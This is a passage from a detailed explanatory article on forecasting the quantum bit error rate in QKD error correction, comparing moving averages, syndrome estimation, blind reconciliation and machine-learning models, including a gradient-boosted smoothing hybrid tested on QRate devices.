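They also examined how much key to measure at a time. If the block is too short, chance affects the count. In a 27,200-bit subblock with a steady 2% error rate, for example, the number of errors typically varies by about 23 from the average of 544. If the block is too long, conditions may change while the devices are collecting it. On the QTI system, the frames used for error correction were about the right size. Processing several frames in parallel made the forecasts worse because the latest result was not yet available when the next frame began.

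The method also has no earlier blocks from which to estimate the first block's error rate. *An Efficient Error Estimation Method in Quantum Key Distribution* (2024) notes that if Alice and Bob correct the first block without an estimate, they may waste key on it. After any sudden change in the error rate, the forecast is at least one block out of date.

### Estimating from the syndrome

Bob can also get an estimate from the current block, by comparing Alice's syndrome with his own. Their parities disagree on a check if it contains an odd number of errors. For a check on d bits and an error rate q, the probability of that is

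P = [1 − (1 − 2q)^d] / 2

If every check covers 30 bits, about 35% of the parities disagree at a QBER of 2% and about 42% at 3%. Bob counts the disagreements and calculates q from their share. At 8%, the share is 49.7%, and it can never exceed 50%, so checks this long give almost no information about high error rates.

Kiktenko, Malyshev and colleagues (2018), in *Error estimation at the information reconciliation stage of quantum key distribution*, adapted the method to codes whose checks differ in length and to frames with filler. Bob ignores every check that includes a punctured bit, because its parity is random. In the other checks, he does not count shortened bits, since they cannot contain errors. He then finds the value of q that makes the observed pattern of agreements and disagreements most likely. To prevent wild estimates, the team also built in the range of error rates normally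 seen on the device, from 1% to 8%.

They tested the method on about four million bits of sifted key from an industrial system. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each forecast in percentage points.

| Frame length (bits) | Previous block | Syndrome | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 40,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

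The syndrome estimate works better on long frames because they have more parities to count. The average of the two estimates was the most accurate at every frame length, since they tend to be wrong at different times. On average, the syndrome estimate was too high by 0.2 points for the shortest frames and 0.08 for the longest.

At a true QBER of 2%, an error of 0.26 percentage points can reduce the safety margin from 15% to 3%. Borisov and colleagues later used 32,000-bit frames, a size between the last two rows of the table, which suggests that a better forecast than the previous block's QBER was possible for those frames too.

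With this approach, Alice must choose a code before she can calculate a syndrome. Kiktenko and colleagues used the previous block's QBER to choose it, so they still needed a forecast. Treeviriyanupab and Zhang had Alice begin with the syndrome of their highest-rate code, which discloses the least. Bob estimated the QBER from this syndrome, and the two then agreed on how much more to disclose. They tested the method only on computer-generated keys. At a QBER of 2%, it gave a root-mean-square error of 0.06 points with no key lost to sampling. With shorter blocks of 16,200 bits and error rates above 7%, a 10% sample was more accurate.

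### Starting without an estimate

In *Blind Reconciliation* (2012), Martinez-Mateo, Elkouss and Martin proposed a method in which Alice begins as if the error rate were as low as the code allows and uses extra rounds if it is higher. A failed attempt uses up no extra key, because Alice would have had to disclose the syndrome she sent in it anyway.

They designed the method for codes of only 2,000 bits, which fit on small, cheap hardware. Even three attempts made correction noticeably more efficient than a single attempt with a fixed mix of filler. Revealing one bit at a time gave the best efficiency, but with 200 filler bits it could take 200 rounds.

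Liu, Wu and Huang (2020), in *Blind information reconciliation with variable step sizes for quantum key distribution*, tried to reduce the number of rounds by making each step larger than the last. In one version, Alice reveals 648 bits in the first extra round, 1,296 in the second and so on, which uses up all 6,480 filler bits in four rounds instead of the ten needed with fixed steps of 648. In simulations, the growing steps reduced the number of rounds when the error rate was high, but efficiency was sometimes slightly worse.

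Even a blind scheme needs a rough estimate of the error rate to choose a code. In the versions that Borisov and colleagues built for comparison, the R = 0.8 code covers QBERs up to 3%. Its syndrome has 6,400 bits, and Alice reveals only filler bits in the extra rounds, so she can disclose at most 6,400 bits of information about the key. To correct a subblock with a QBER of 8%, Alice must disclose at least 10,939 bits. If the error rate jumps to 8% while the R = 0.8 code is in use, extra rounds cannot correct the frame.

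### The 2022 moving average

Borisov and colleagues kept the extra rounds as a backup but added a forecast for every frame. They used an exponential moving average of the error rates in recent verified frames, which later became the baseline for the machine learning models. After each frame, the system calculates

new average = 0.33 × QBER of the latest frame + 0.67 × previous average

The smoothing factor is 0.33, which the team chose by experiment. A larger value would follow changes faster but would also react more to random fluctuations. Each forecast is calculated afresh, starting from the frame six places back. The latest frame counts for 33% of the forecast, the one before it for 22% and the next for 15%. The oldest of the six counts for about 14%, more than either of the two frames after it, because it supplies the starting value.

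The average works well when the error rate drifts slowly, but it lags behind a jump. Suppose the QBER has been steady at 2% and suddenly rises to 8%. The table assumes that Bob eventually corrects every frame, so each frame's true QBER enters the average.

| Frames at 8% already corrected | Forecast for the next frame | Bits disclosed at first | f_EC of the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4,424 | 0.40 |
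| 1 | 4.0% | about 7,550 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 5.3% | about 9,360 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 6.2% | about 10,480 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 6.8% | about 11,200 | 1.02 |

The first four frames after the jump all start below the Shannon limit, so Alice and Bob should expect each to need extra rounds. The forecast reaches 8% only once the average contains six frames from after the jump.

### From forecast to code

The forecast first gives a target code rate:

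R = 1 − 1.15 × h₂(forecast QBER)

For a forecast of 2%, this is 0.84. The system then works out how many punctured and shortened bits each of its nine codes, from R = 0.5 to R = 0.9, would need to disclose the right amount. It rejects a code if either number is negative, if the code cannot take that many punctured bits, or if the forecast is above the highest error rate the code can correct. From the remaining codes, it picks the one with the highest rate.

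At an error rate of 2%, the R = 0.9 code is ruled out because it has only 3,200 parities and Alice has to disclose 4,424 bits. The threshold of the R = 0.85 code is slightly too low, so the system uses R = 0.8.

If the forecast is above about 9%, the target falls below 0.5, and the system uses the R = 0.5 code with all the filler shortened. If the forecast is below about 1.1%, it uses the R = 0.9 code with as many punctured bits as that code allows.

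### Sudden jumps and failed frames

The system uses decoy pulses to catch jumps in the error rate that the moving average would miss. Alice and Bob know the decoy error rates for all 50 subblocks in a block before they start correcting errors, so the system can calculate the mean and standard deviation of these rates. If a subblock's decoy error rate is at least three standard deviations from the mean, the system uses that rate as the forecast instead of the moving average.

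This forecast tends to be slightly too high. In the team's set-up, a signal pulse contains 0.30 photons on average and a weak decoy pulse only 0.09. False detector counts therefore make up a larger share of Bob's detections from decoys, and half of those false counts are errors. The team accepted the decoy rate as an upper bound because a forecast that is too high does less harm than one that is too low.

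The three-sigma test is better at catching short bursts than long ones, because a long burst raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the decoy error rate is 8% in one subblock and 2% in the other 49. The bad subblock is then seven standard deviations above the mean, so the test catches it. If ten of the 50 subblocks are at 8%, each is only two standard deviations above the mean. The test misses them all, and the system has to rely on the moving average.

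Small jumps in the error rate can also go unnoticed. With the published pulse settings, Bob detects roughly 15% as many weak decoy pulses as signal pulses, or about 4,000 per subblock. At a QBER of 2%, chance alone gives the decoy error rate a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so a jump of half a point would usually stay below the threshold.

If a frame fails verification, its true QBER is unknown, so the system enters a penalty value of 50% into the average. After one failure at an otherwise steady 2%, the formula forecasts 17.8%, 12.6% and 9.1% for the next three frames. All three are high enough to trigger the R = 0.5 code with no punctured bits, which discloses 16,000 bits per subblock, more than four times the Shannon limit.

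Borisov and colleagues describe this as a temporary loss of efficiency that makes the next frame more likely to succeed. Over those three subblocks, Alice discloses about 35,000 more bits than she would with a correct forecast, which is more than the failed subblock contained. This loss is acceptable only if failures are rare.

### The tests on QRate's devices

Failures were rare in the team's tests. Even at the highest signal loss, 20 dB, the FER of the new scheme stayed below 0.1%.

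The team ran four schemes on the same data, all with 32,000-bit frames:

| Scheme | Forecast for each frame | Who decodes | Bits revealed in extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 2022 scheme | yes | Bob | depends on f_EC and the forecast |
| Symmetric scheme with the new forecast | yes | both | least certain bits |
| Blind, fixed steps | no | Bob | 480 each time, up to 10 rounds |
| Blind, growing steps | no | Bob | 480, 960, 1,440, 1,920 |

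The new scheme produced about 20% more secret key than the blind scheme with fixed steps and about 40% more than the one with growing steps. It produced practically the same amount as the symmetric scheme, although only Bob had to decode. It could also process about twice as many bits per second as any of the other three.

The forecast accounts for only part of these gains. The new scheme also chose its codes differently, used smaller steps at first and could reveal bits of the key itself when the filler ran out. The blind schemes were limited to a fixed number of rounds, and at 20 dB they lost up to 10% of their frames. Borisov and colleagues had also adapted both blind schemes from designs with other frame lengths, and they warn that such schemes' results depend heavily on the settings.

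The evidence for the forecast itself is a graph of one run at 20 dB, in which the QBER rises from 2% to as much as 8% for about 50 frames. The forecast follows the QBER closely, but the paper gives no figure for the average error. The team also did not compare the moving average with a simpler forecast, such as the previous frame's QBER, with the rest of the scheme unchanged.

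## How do the new models predict the error rate?

In the 2022 system, Borisov and colleagues calculated the forecast from the error rates of recent frames and used the decoy pulses only in a separate test for sudden jumps. The new models combine both kinds of data in one calculation. Most of them learned how much weight to give each measurement by training on recordings from real transmitters.

In the journal abstract, Nigmatullin and colleagues describe this as turning error estimation into time-series prediction, which forecasts a quantity from its past values and related measurements. They contrast it with methods based on physical models and statistics, which they think handle outliers and changing conditions poorly. Researchers have also tried to predict the secret key rate and the final key length in this way, according to the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum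 Key Distribution* (2026).

### The forecasting task

In their conference slides, Nigmatullin and colleagues describe each frame by six numbers, an error rate E and a detection rate Q for each of three types of pulse:

| Type of pulse | Error rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | E_μ | Q_μ |
| First decoy | E_ν1 | Q_ν1 |
| Second decoy | E_ν2 | Q_ν2 |

In the code repository, rmnigm defines Q as the number of bits received divided by the number sent. If Alice sends a million pulses of one type and Bob detects 5,000 of them, Q is 0.005.

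The six numbers for frame t form a list, y_t. A model's input, x_t, consists of the latest list and the d lists before it:

x_t = (y_t, y_(t−1), …, y_(t−d))

The forecast is the expected signal error rate of the next frame, given that input:

forecast QBER = E[E_μ of frame t+1 | x_t]

The bold E in the original formula stands for "expected value", which here is the average QBER over all occasions when the recent measurements had the given values. No other forecast based on the same measurements has a smaller mean squared error.

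An expected value can still be a poor guide to a single frame. Suppose that after a certain pattern of measurements, the next frame has a QBER of 2% half the time and 8% the other half. The expected value is 5%, which never occurs. With the 2022 rule for choosing a code, Alice would first disclose about 8,960 bits. That is too few if the QBER is 8%, where the Shannon limit is 10,939 bits, and more than twice the minimum if it is 2%. Squared error is also the same whether a forecast is one point too low or one point too high, although a low forecast usually does more harm to error correction.

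### What the decoy pulses add

Alice and Bob know a frame's decoy error rates before they correct the frame, because they can compare the decoy bits openly. Decoy and signal pulses pass through the same fibre and reach the same detectors, so a fault that affects one type normally affects the other. NUST MISIS says the model uses decoy data because the data can reveal sudden changes in the channel or in Bob's detectors, which the model then accounts for when it predicts the signal error rate.

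The detection rates help to show what kind of change has occurred. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 detections are false counts. Half of these give the wrong bit, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the QBER. If the fibre then lets through half as much light, Bob gets 495 real detections in the same time instead of 990, but still 10 false ones. The detection rate falls by almost half, and the false counts add about one percentage point to the QBER. If the fibre rotates the polarisation instead, the error rates rise while the detection rates may barely change.

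The published descriptions differ on whether the models use the decoy data of the frame whose error rate they are forecasting. In the slides, the models use input up to frame t to forecast frame t+1, so the latest decoy data come from the previous frame. According to rmnigm, the models use past values of the signal error rate but current values of the additional series.

The difference matters most when the error rate jumps. If the QBER rises from 2% to 8% between two frames, the input to a model that uses only earlier data may contain no sign of the change, and the model will predict about 2% for the first bad frame. A model that uses current decoy data can adjust its prediction for that frame. The 2022 system already used current decoy data before error correction, so the data are available in time.

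The descriptions also differ on the number of inputs. The slides list six series. In the repository, rmnigm also describes six, two for each of three types of pulse, but then refers to "a time series of seven variables" without naming the seventh. The 2023 plan listed by MIEM HSE also included a theoretical model, but the six series in the slides are all direct measurements. NUST MISIS mentions only "a range of additional system parameters" and names the error rates and detection probabilities of the decoy pulses.

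### The models the team compared

Nigmatullin and colleagues compared eight models, including the existing exponential smoothing, which is the same method as the 2022 system's moving average. Smoothing works because neighbouring frames tend to have similar error rates (strong autocorrelation). According to the slides, however, its mean squared error is high in non-stationary stretches, when the typical error rate is changing.

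ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a standard statistical method that forecasts by adding up recent values and recent forecasting errors, each multiplied by a weight learned from the data. If the level of the series drifts, ARIMA can use the changes from one frame to the next instead of the values themselves. Exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA with a single adjustable weight.

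Kernel regression assumes no particular shape for the relationship between past and future. In its simplest form, it forecasts the error rate by averaging what followed similar situations in the training data, with the closest matches weighted most heavily. If error rates usually rose after the decoy error rate went up, a similar increase now produces a higher forecast.

Three of the models are neural networks. The simplest, the multilayer perceptron, takes all the input numbers at once and passes them through several layers of units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's forecasts as close as possible to the recorded error rates. The perceptron's design doesn't account for the order of the frames, so it has to learn from the data that the latest frame may matter more than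 an older one.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes the frames in order and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each frame to the next. Adjustable gates determine how much of the memory to keep, what to add to it and what to use for the forecast, so an event many frames ago can still influence the forecast. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, processes the whole window at once. It calculates how relevant each frame is to every other and combines their information accordingly. Transformers usually have many weights and need a lot of training data.

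Gradient boosting, the seventh model, uses regression trees. A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the latest decoy error rate was above 4%. Each path through the questions ends in a number, the average outcome of the training examples that followed that path. A small tree is a crude model, so gradient boosting combines many of them. It starts by forecasting a constant, usually the average of all the training values, and calculates the error for each training example. It then fits a tree to these errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the forecast, and repeats the process with the errors that remain.

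The word "gradient" in the name comes from calculus. For squared error, the remaining errors point along the negative gradient, the direction of change in the forecasts that reduces the total error fastest.

The eighth model is a hybrid of gradient boosting and exponential smoothing. It had the lowest prediction errors on recorded data, and the team used it in the first experiment on real transmitters.

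Part of the difference between the models may come from their inputs. Exponential smoothing and basic ARIMA use only past signal error rates, while the other methods can use all six series. Nigmatullin and colleagues do not report a test in which every model had the same inputs, or one without the decoy data. An advantage over smoothing could therefore come from the additional data, the method or both.

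### Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing

The team calls the hybrid "gradient boosted exponential smoothing". It differs from ordinary gradient boosting in its starting point. Instead of a constant, the first forecast is the one from exponential smoothing, and the trees correct it. The slides give the formula as

ŷ = f_AR(x) + α·f_GB(x)

Here ŷ is the forecast QBER, f_AR(x) is the smoothing forecast and f_GB(x) is the combined output of the trees. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning calculated from the series' own past. The factor α scales the trees' correction, so α = 0 leaves only the smoothing forecast and α = 1 applies the full correction.

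To train the trees, the team minimises the sum

Σ (y_i − f_AR(x_i) − f_GB(x_i))²

over the training frames, where y_i is the true QBER of frame i. The smoothing forecast is already fixed at this stage, so y_i − f_AR(x_i) is simply the amount by which smoothing got the frame wrong. The trees learn to predict that amount from the recent measurements. The factor α appears in the forecast but not in this sum.

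The following example uses made-up numbers for four frames, with a jump in the error rate at frame 3. The smoothing forecasts start from an average of 2.0% and use the baseline's smoothing factor of 0.33. For simplicity, the example uses a single tree with one question, sets α to 1, and takes the decoy error rate from the current frame, as in the repository's description.

| Frame | Decoy error rate | Smoothing forecast | True QBER | Error left over (points) | Tree's correction (points) | Hybrid forecast |
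|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% | +0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.9% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 5.0% | +3.0 | +2.6 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 5.2% | +2.2 | +2.6 | 5.6% |

The training procedure chooses the split that best separates large leftover errors from small ones. Sorted by decoy error rate, the four frames can be split in three ways. Separating frames 1 and 2 from frames 3 and 4 leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.34, compared with 4.49 and 6.02 for the other two splits. The tree's threshold is therefore a decoy error rate somewhere between 2.8% and 5.9%, say 4%. At or below the threshold, the correction is the average leftover error of frames 1 and 2, which is zero. Above it, the correction is the average for frames 3 and 4, which is 2.6 points.

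For frame 3, smoothing alone would forecast 2.0%, and Alice would first disclose 4,424 bits, 57% of the Shannon limit for a QBER of 5%. With the hybrid's forecast of 4.6%, she would disclose about 8,420 bits, or 108% of the limit. That is below the target of 115%, but Bob might correct the frame at the first attempt. With α = 0.5, the hybrid's correction to the forecast would be half as large, and the forecast would be 3.3%.

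The forecast is now 0.4 points too low for frame 3 and 0.4 points too high for frame 4. A second tree would reduce these errors, a third would reduce the errors that remained, and so on. But this example tests the model on the same four frames it was trained on, which any flexible model can fit well. A fair test needs frames that were not used in training.

Starting from the smoothing forecast also avoids a limitation of trees. A tree can only return averages of values from its training data, so plain gradient boosting is unlikely to forecast an error rate of 8% if its training data contained very few above 6%. In the hybrid, the smoothing forecast rises with the error rate, whatever level it reaches, and the trees only predict the difference between that forecast and the actual rate. Their predictions can still be wrong if the difference depends on conditions that were missing from the training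 data.

### "Lightweight" and "interpretable"

In the English abstract, Nigmatullin and colleagues call models such as the hybrid "lightweight and interpretable". The Russian abstract has "computationally light classical algorithms" and does not mention interpretability.

A model of this type needs little computation because it uses only simple arithmetic. It smooths the data with a weighted average of a few numbers, makes one comparison per level in each tree, and adds up the results. A neural network typically multiplies its inputs by large tables of weights, layer after layer. The team notes in the slides that the hybrid needs no additional transformations. Speed matters because the 2022 system allows only a few milliseconds to correct a frame. Neither the slides nor the abstract gives the running time or memory use of any model, so it is unknown how much time or memory the hybrid saves.

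"Interpretable" means that people can follow how the model arrives at a forecast. The smoothing part is easy to follow, and so is a single tree. In the example, the forecast went up by 2.6 points because the decoy error rate was above 4%. A sum of many trees is harder to follow because each input may appear in hundreds of questions. Engineers can still split any forecast into the smoothing value and the correction, and measure how much each input contributes overall. The slides and the abstract contain no such analysis, so they do not show which of the six series the model relies on most.

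### What outsiders can and cannot check

The hybrid's formula is public, but the slides, the abstract and the repository's description omit the number and depth of its trees, the value of α, and the value of d, which sets how many past frames the model uses. They also omit the amount of training data, the period it covers and the sizes of the neural networks. The slides use α for the baseline's smoothing factor of 0.33 as well, and it is unclear whether the hybrid's α has the same value.

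The code in the public repository is mostly in Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with notes and results. *rmnigm / qber-forecasting*, an automatically generated record of the repository on Ecosyste.ms, lists the software the code depends on, including CatBoost, a gradient boosting library; statsmodels, which provides methods such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA; and PyTorch, which is used for neural networks. The list matches the families of models in the slides, but it does not show which library produced which result. The record also shows no licence, so others can read the code but have no general permission to reuse it.

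In 2025, the organisers of AIDAO, an international student contest in AI, published a related data set of recordings from real key generation, with the same block sizes and nine code rates as in the 2022 system. ITMO, a university in St Petersburg whose students won the contest, reported that Derkach's laboratory at HSE and QRate had developed the task for the qualifying round.

The 50 columns of the AIDAO data include error rates, counts of pulses sent and received, detector temperatures and the voltages that control the polarisation. The temperatures and voltages are not among the six series in the slides. The three types of pulse are signal, decoy and vacuum. If the 2024 models used the same types, their second decoy is the vacuum pulse, whose detection rate directly measures false counts.

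Contestants had to choose a code and a mix of filler bits for each frame, which goes further than forecasting the QBER. The organisers supplied a simple starting solution that used a model called DLinear to predict the next eight error rates from the previous 160. Nothing in the contest description suggests that Nigmatullin and colleagues used these settings, and the organisers do not say that the team's models were trained on the contest recordings.

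### The "neural network" in the headline

The term "neural network" appears only in the headline of the NUST MISIS announcement. The text refers to "machine learning algorithms", a broader category that includes decision trees. www1.ru, citing the university's press service, used the phrase "lightweight machine learning systems", which is closer to the research.

The team did build neural networks, but as competitors to the model it recommends. Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing itself contains none.

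Nigmatullin and colleagues' conclusion that light models can outperform complex neural networks also has limits. A neural network's performance depends on its size, its training and the amount of data, and without these details, outsiders cannot judge how strong the networks in the comparison were. The Russian abstract makes a stronger claim than the English one, that the lighter algorithms outperform neural networks "in real experiments". The comparison with neural networks in the slides used recorded data. In the two experiments on working transmitters that the slides describe, the team compared tree-based models with the old moving average and did not include a neural network.

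## Did the predictions improve error correction on real devices?

In one of the two experiments on working transmitters, a new model lowered f_EC by 1.4% compared with the old moving average. In the other, a different new model made no measurable difference. The forecasts improved more clearly on recorded data, where the best model's errors were 20% to 28% smaller than the moving average's, depending on the measure.

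All of these figures come from the October 2024 slides by Nigmatullin and colleagues. In the abstract of their journal article, they claim "significant improvements" but give no numbers. The article came out thirteen months after the talk, so it may contain newer results.

### Accuracy on recorded data

The team scored its eight models with four standard measures. To see how they work, suppose three frames have true QBERs of 2%, 2% and 5%, and a model forecasts 2.1%, 1.9% and 3.5%. Its errors are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points.

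| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average the sizes of the errors | 0.57 points |
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Square the errors, average them, take the square root | 0.87 points |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | Divide each error by the true QBER, then average | 13% |
| Coefficient of determination (R²) | 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true QBERs from their mean) | 0.62 |

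RMSE gives large misses more weight than MAE does. In the example, the 1.5-point miss accounts for 88% of the total absolute error but 99% of the squared error. R² compares the model with a crude forecast that always predicts the average QBER of the test frames. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than that forecast scores 0.

The table lists the models from the highest RMSE to the lowest, with errors converted to percentage points.

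| Model | R² | RMSE (points) | MAE (points) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing (the baseline) | 0.429 | 0.543 | 0.336 | 13.2% |
| Transformer | 0.385 | 0.520 | 0.303 | 11.8% |
| ARIMA | 0.560 | 0.477 | 0.279 | 10.9% |
| Kernel regression | 0.587 | 0.462 | 0.268 | 10.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.588 | 0.461 | 0.267 | 10.1% |
| LSTM | 0.618 | 0.452 | 0.277 | 10.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.626 | 0.435 | 0.252 | 9.7% |
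| Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing (the hybrid) | 0.628 | 0.434 | 0.245 | 9.5% |

The hybrid performed best on all four measures. It reduced RMSE by 20% and MAE by 27% compared with exponential smoothing. The smaller reduction in RMSE suggests that the hybrid reduced ordinary errors more than occasional large ones.

The hybrid's lead over plain gradient boosting is tiny. Starting from the smoothing forecast lowered the RMSE from 0.435 to 0.434 points and the MAE from 0.252 to 0.245. Nigmatullin and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is unclear from the slides whether the hybrid would also be more accurate on another set of recordings.

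ARIMA, a textbook method, achieved about 60% of the hybrid's reduction in RMSE. If the team used ordinary ARIMA, which works only from past signal error rates, more than half of the improvement did not require decoy data or decision trees. Some of the improvement might come from better weights, since the baseline's smoothing factor is fixed at 0.33. The slides include no test of exponential smoothing with a newly fitted factor.

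Apart from the transformer, the neural networks were not much less accurate than the hybrid. The LSTM's RMSE was 4% higher than the hybrid's, and the perceptron's MAE was 9% higher. This supports the team's view that a light model is good enough for the task, but the margin is modest.

The forecasts could still be improved. Dividing the MAE by the MAPE suggests that the test frames had QBERs of roughly 2.6%. At that error rate, chance alone moves the measured QBER of a 27,200-bit subblock by about 0.1 percentage points, which no forecast of the underlying rate could avoid. The hybrid's RMSE is more than four times that.

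### The transformer's scores

The transformer has a lower RMSE than exponential smoothing but also a lower R². Both measures depend on the sum of squared errors, so if the two models had forecast the same frames, the one with the lower RMSE would have the higher R².

The team may have tested the transformer on different frames from the other models, for example because the transformer needed a longer history before its first forecast. RMSE² / (1 − R²) equals the variance of the true QBERs, so it should be the same for every model tested on the same frames. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.72 points for smoothing, ARIMA, kernel regression and the perceptron, but only 0.66 for the transformer. Averaging the scores of several recordings could also cause a mismatch, and the slide's title refers to "test datasets" in the plural. The slides do not explain the difference.

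The same calculation gives 0.73 points for the LSTM and 0.71 for the two boosting models. These differences are far too small to explain the hybrid's lead over smoothing, but they are another reason to give little weight to gaps of one or two per cent between models.

### The hybrid on working transmitters

For the first live experiment, the team trained the hybrid on the whole data set and connected it to real transmitters as a small separate service. The service used Apache Thrift, software that lets programs written in different languages exchange data. The average f_EC was 1.349 with the hybrid and 1.368 with the moving average.

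A test of whether the two averages were equal gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. If the two methods were equally efficient, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in a million experiments. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the test's assumptions hold.

The true p-value could be much larger than 10⁻⁶. Standard tests of this kind treat every measurement as independent, but neighbouring frames have similar error rates and so tend to have similar f_EC values. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames. The slides do not name the test or mention a correction for this.

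The comparison also depends on whether both methods processed the same frames. If the team ran one method after the other, a change in the channel between runs could produce part of the gap. Conditions can have a large effect. The moving average's own f_EC fell from 1.368 in this experiment to 1.230 in the next, a difference seven times as large as the hybrid's gain.

Both results with the hybrid are also outside the 1.2 to 1.3 range that the team calls usual for f_EC. With the hybrid, Alice disclosed about 35% more than the theoretical minimum, instead of about 37%.

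### What the gain is worth

A small p-value indicates that a difference is probably real but does not measure its size. The next table shows what the change from 1.368 to 1.349 means for a subblock of 27,200 bits. The slides do not give the QBER during the experiment, so the table assumes three values. The last column applies the key length formula of Borisov and colleagues to the ideal case, with perfect single photons and no failed frames.

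| Assumed QBER | Disclosed with the moving average | Disclosed with the hybrid | Bits saved | Extra secret key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,263 | 5,190 | 73 | 0.4% |
| 3% | 7,233 | 7,133 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 10,657 | 10,509 | 148 | 1.7% |

At a QBER of 3%, the hybrid saves about 100 bits per subblock, or 5,000 bits in a full block of 1.36 million. Under the ideal formula, that is 0.7% of the secret key, or about 200 extra bits per second for a device that generates 30 kilobits of secret key per second, as QRate's equipment did in the 2021 Moscow network. A real device keeps a smaller share of the sifted key than the ideal formula allows, so the saving would be a somewhat larger share of its output. If only 30% of the sifted key became secret, for example, 100 bits per subblock would be 1.2% of the secret key.

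The assumed 3% may be too high, though. In the 2022 tests on QRate's devices, the average QBER rose from 1.19% with no channel loss to 2.4% at 20 dB. At those error rates, the saving would be 48 to 84 bits.

A slight increase in failed frames could cancel the gain. In the ideal case at a QBER of 3%, seven more failures per thousand frames would lose as much key as the better f_EC adds. The 2022 system had fewer than one failure per thousand. The slides do not give the frame error rate for either method, so they do not show whether the transmitters produced more secret key with the hybrid.

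### Why a better forecast helped so little

The hybrid's RMSE on recorded data was 20% lower than the moving average's, but f_EC improved by only 1.4%, partly because the extra rounds already correct many poor forecasts.

The table shows the f_EC of the first attempt if the true QBER is 3%, the system aims for an f_EC of 1.15, as in 2022, and each method's prediction is off by its RMSE.

| Direction of the miss | Smoothing (off by 0.54 points) | Hybrid (off by 0.43 points) |
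|---|---|---|
| Forecast too high | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Forecast too low | 0.98 | 1.02 |

When both forecasts are too high, the hybrid saves 0.03, or about 160 bits. When both are too low, Bob's first decoding attempt will probably fail with either method, because 0.98 is below the Shannon limit and 1.02 leaves almost no margin for an imperfect code. Extra rounds then make up the shortfall, and the final total depends more on how much extra information the code needs than on the forecast. On such frames, a better forecast mainly reduces the number of rounds, which f_EC barely reflects.

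The forecasts could therefore reduce processing time more than they reduce the number of disclosed bits. In the conclusion of the slides, Nigmatullin and colleagues say that the new forecasts "improve the quantum key correction speed" on real transmitters. But for the two experiments they report only f_EC, not processing times, number of rounds or throughput.

Forecasts can also remove only part of the excess disclosure. If the transmitters still aimed for 1.15, the moving average ended up 0.218 above the target and the new hybrid model 0.199 above it, so the hybrid removed about 9% of the excess. The rest comes from forecasting errors and from frames that need extra bits even when the forecast is good.

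### The experiment with retraining

The hybrid became less accurate under conditions unlike those in its training data. The team calls such cases "OOD samples", short for "out of distribution". For the second live experiment, the team switched to gradient boosting with periodic retraining, so that the model could learn from new frames while the transmitters were running.

This time the average f_EC was 1.229 with machine learning and 1.230 with the moving average. At a QBER of 3%, the difference amounts to about five bits per subblock. The p-value was about 0.257, so if the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in four. Nigmatullin and colleagues report no significant improvement.

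A result like this can mean that there was no real gain or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Here the published numbers support the first explanation. If the team used a standard two-sided test, a gap of about 0.001 with a p-value of 0.257 implies a standard error (the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured gap) of at most 0.002, even allowing for rounding. A gain of 0.019, as in the experiment with the hybrid, would be at least nine times the standard error and clearly detectable. The earlier caution about related frames applies here too, but their effect would have to be very large to hide such a gain.

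The experiment does not show whether retraining solved the problem of unfamiliar conditions. The team changed the model as well as the training method, and the moving average's much better f_EC suggests that the conditions were different too. A fair test would run the hybrid, the retrained model and the moving average on the same frames. The slides also don't state how often the model was retrained or how many recent frames it learned from.

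Nigmatullin and colleagues give two reasons why performance can fall in some conditions. The models have difficulty generalising to situations they have not seen, and stable periods dominate the collected data. If 990 of 1,000 training frames come from stable periods, the trees have only ten examples of a jump to learn from. Those ten may all have the same cause, such as a disturbance in the fibre, in which case the model would learn nothing from them about a failing detector.

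Retraining on recent frames does not necessarily help, because those frames are usually stable too. After a sudden change, it takes time to collect examples of the new conditions, whereas the moving average needs no training and reaches the new level within six frames. The moving average also forecasts well in stable periods, which leaves little for machine learning to improve. Such a model is most useful during changes that are large enough to make the moving average inaccurate but similar to changes in the training data.

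### What the team did not report

Borisov and colleagues published far more detail about their 2022 tests than the slides contain about the new ones.

| | 2022 tests | Live tests of the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frames | 45,000 per level of loss | not given |
| Channel loss | 0 to 20 dB | not given |
| Average QBER | 1.19% to 2.4% | not given |
| f_EC | graph for each level of loss | one average per method and experiment |
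| Frame error rate | below 0.1% | not given |
| Throughput | graph for each level of loss | not given |
| Secret key length and rate | graphs for each level of loss | not given |

The most important omission is the secret key rate. Borisov and colleagues define it as the length of the secret key divided by the time taken to produce it, and they call it even more crucial for practical systems than the efficiency measures. This rate would show whether a lower f_EC came with more failures or slower processing. In the slides, the team instead compares algorithms mainly by f_EC.

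The slides describe the baseline only as exponential smoothing, or "EMA", but the full 2022 system also had the decoy check for sudden jumps. If the live tests left out that check, part of the hybrid's gain may come from decoy information that the old system already used, and the hybrid's advantage over the full system would be smaller than 1.4%.

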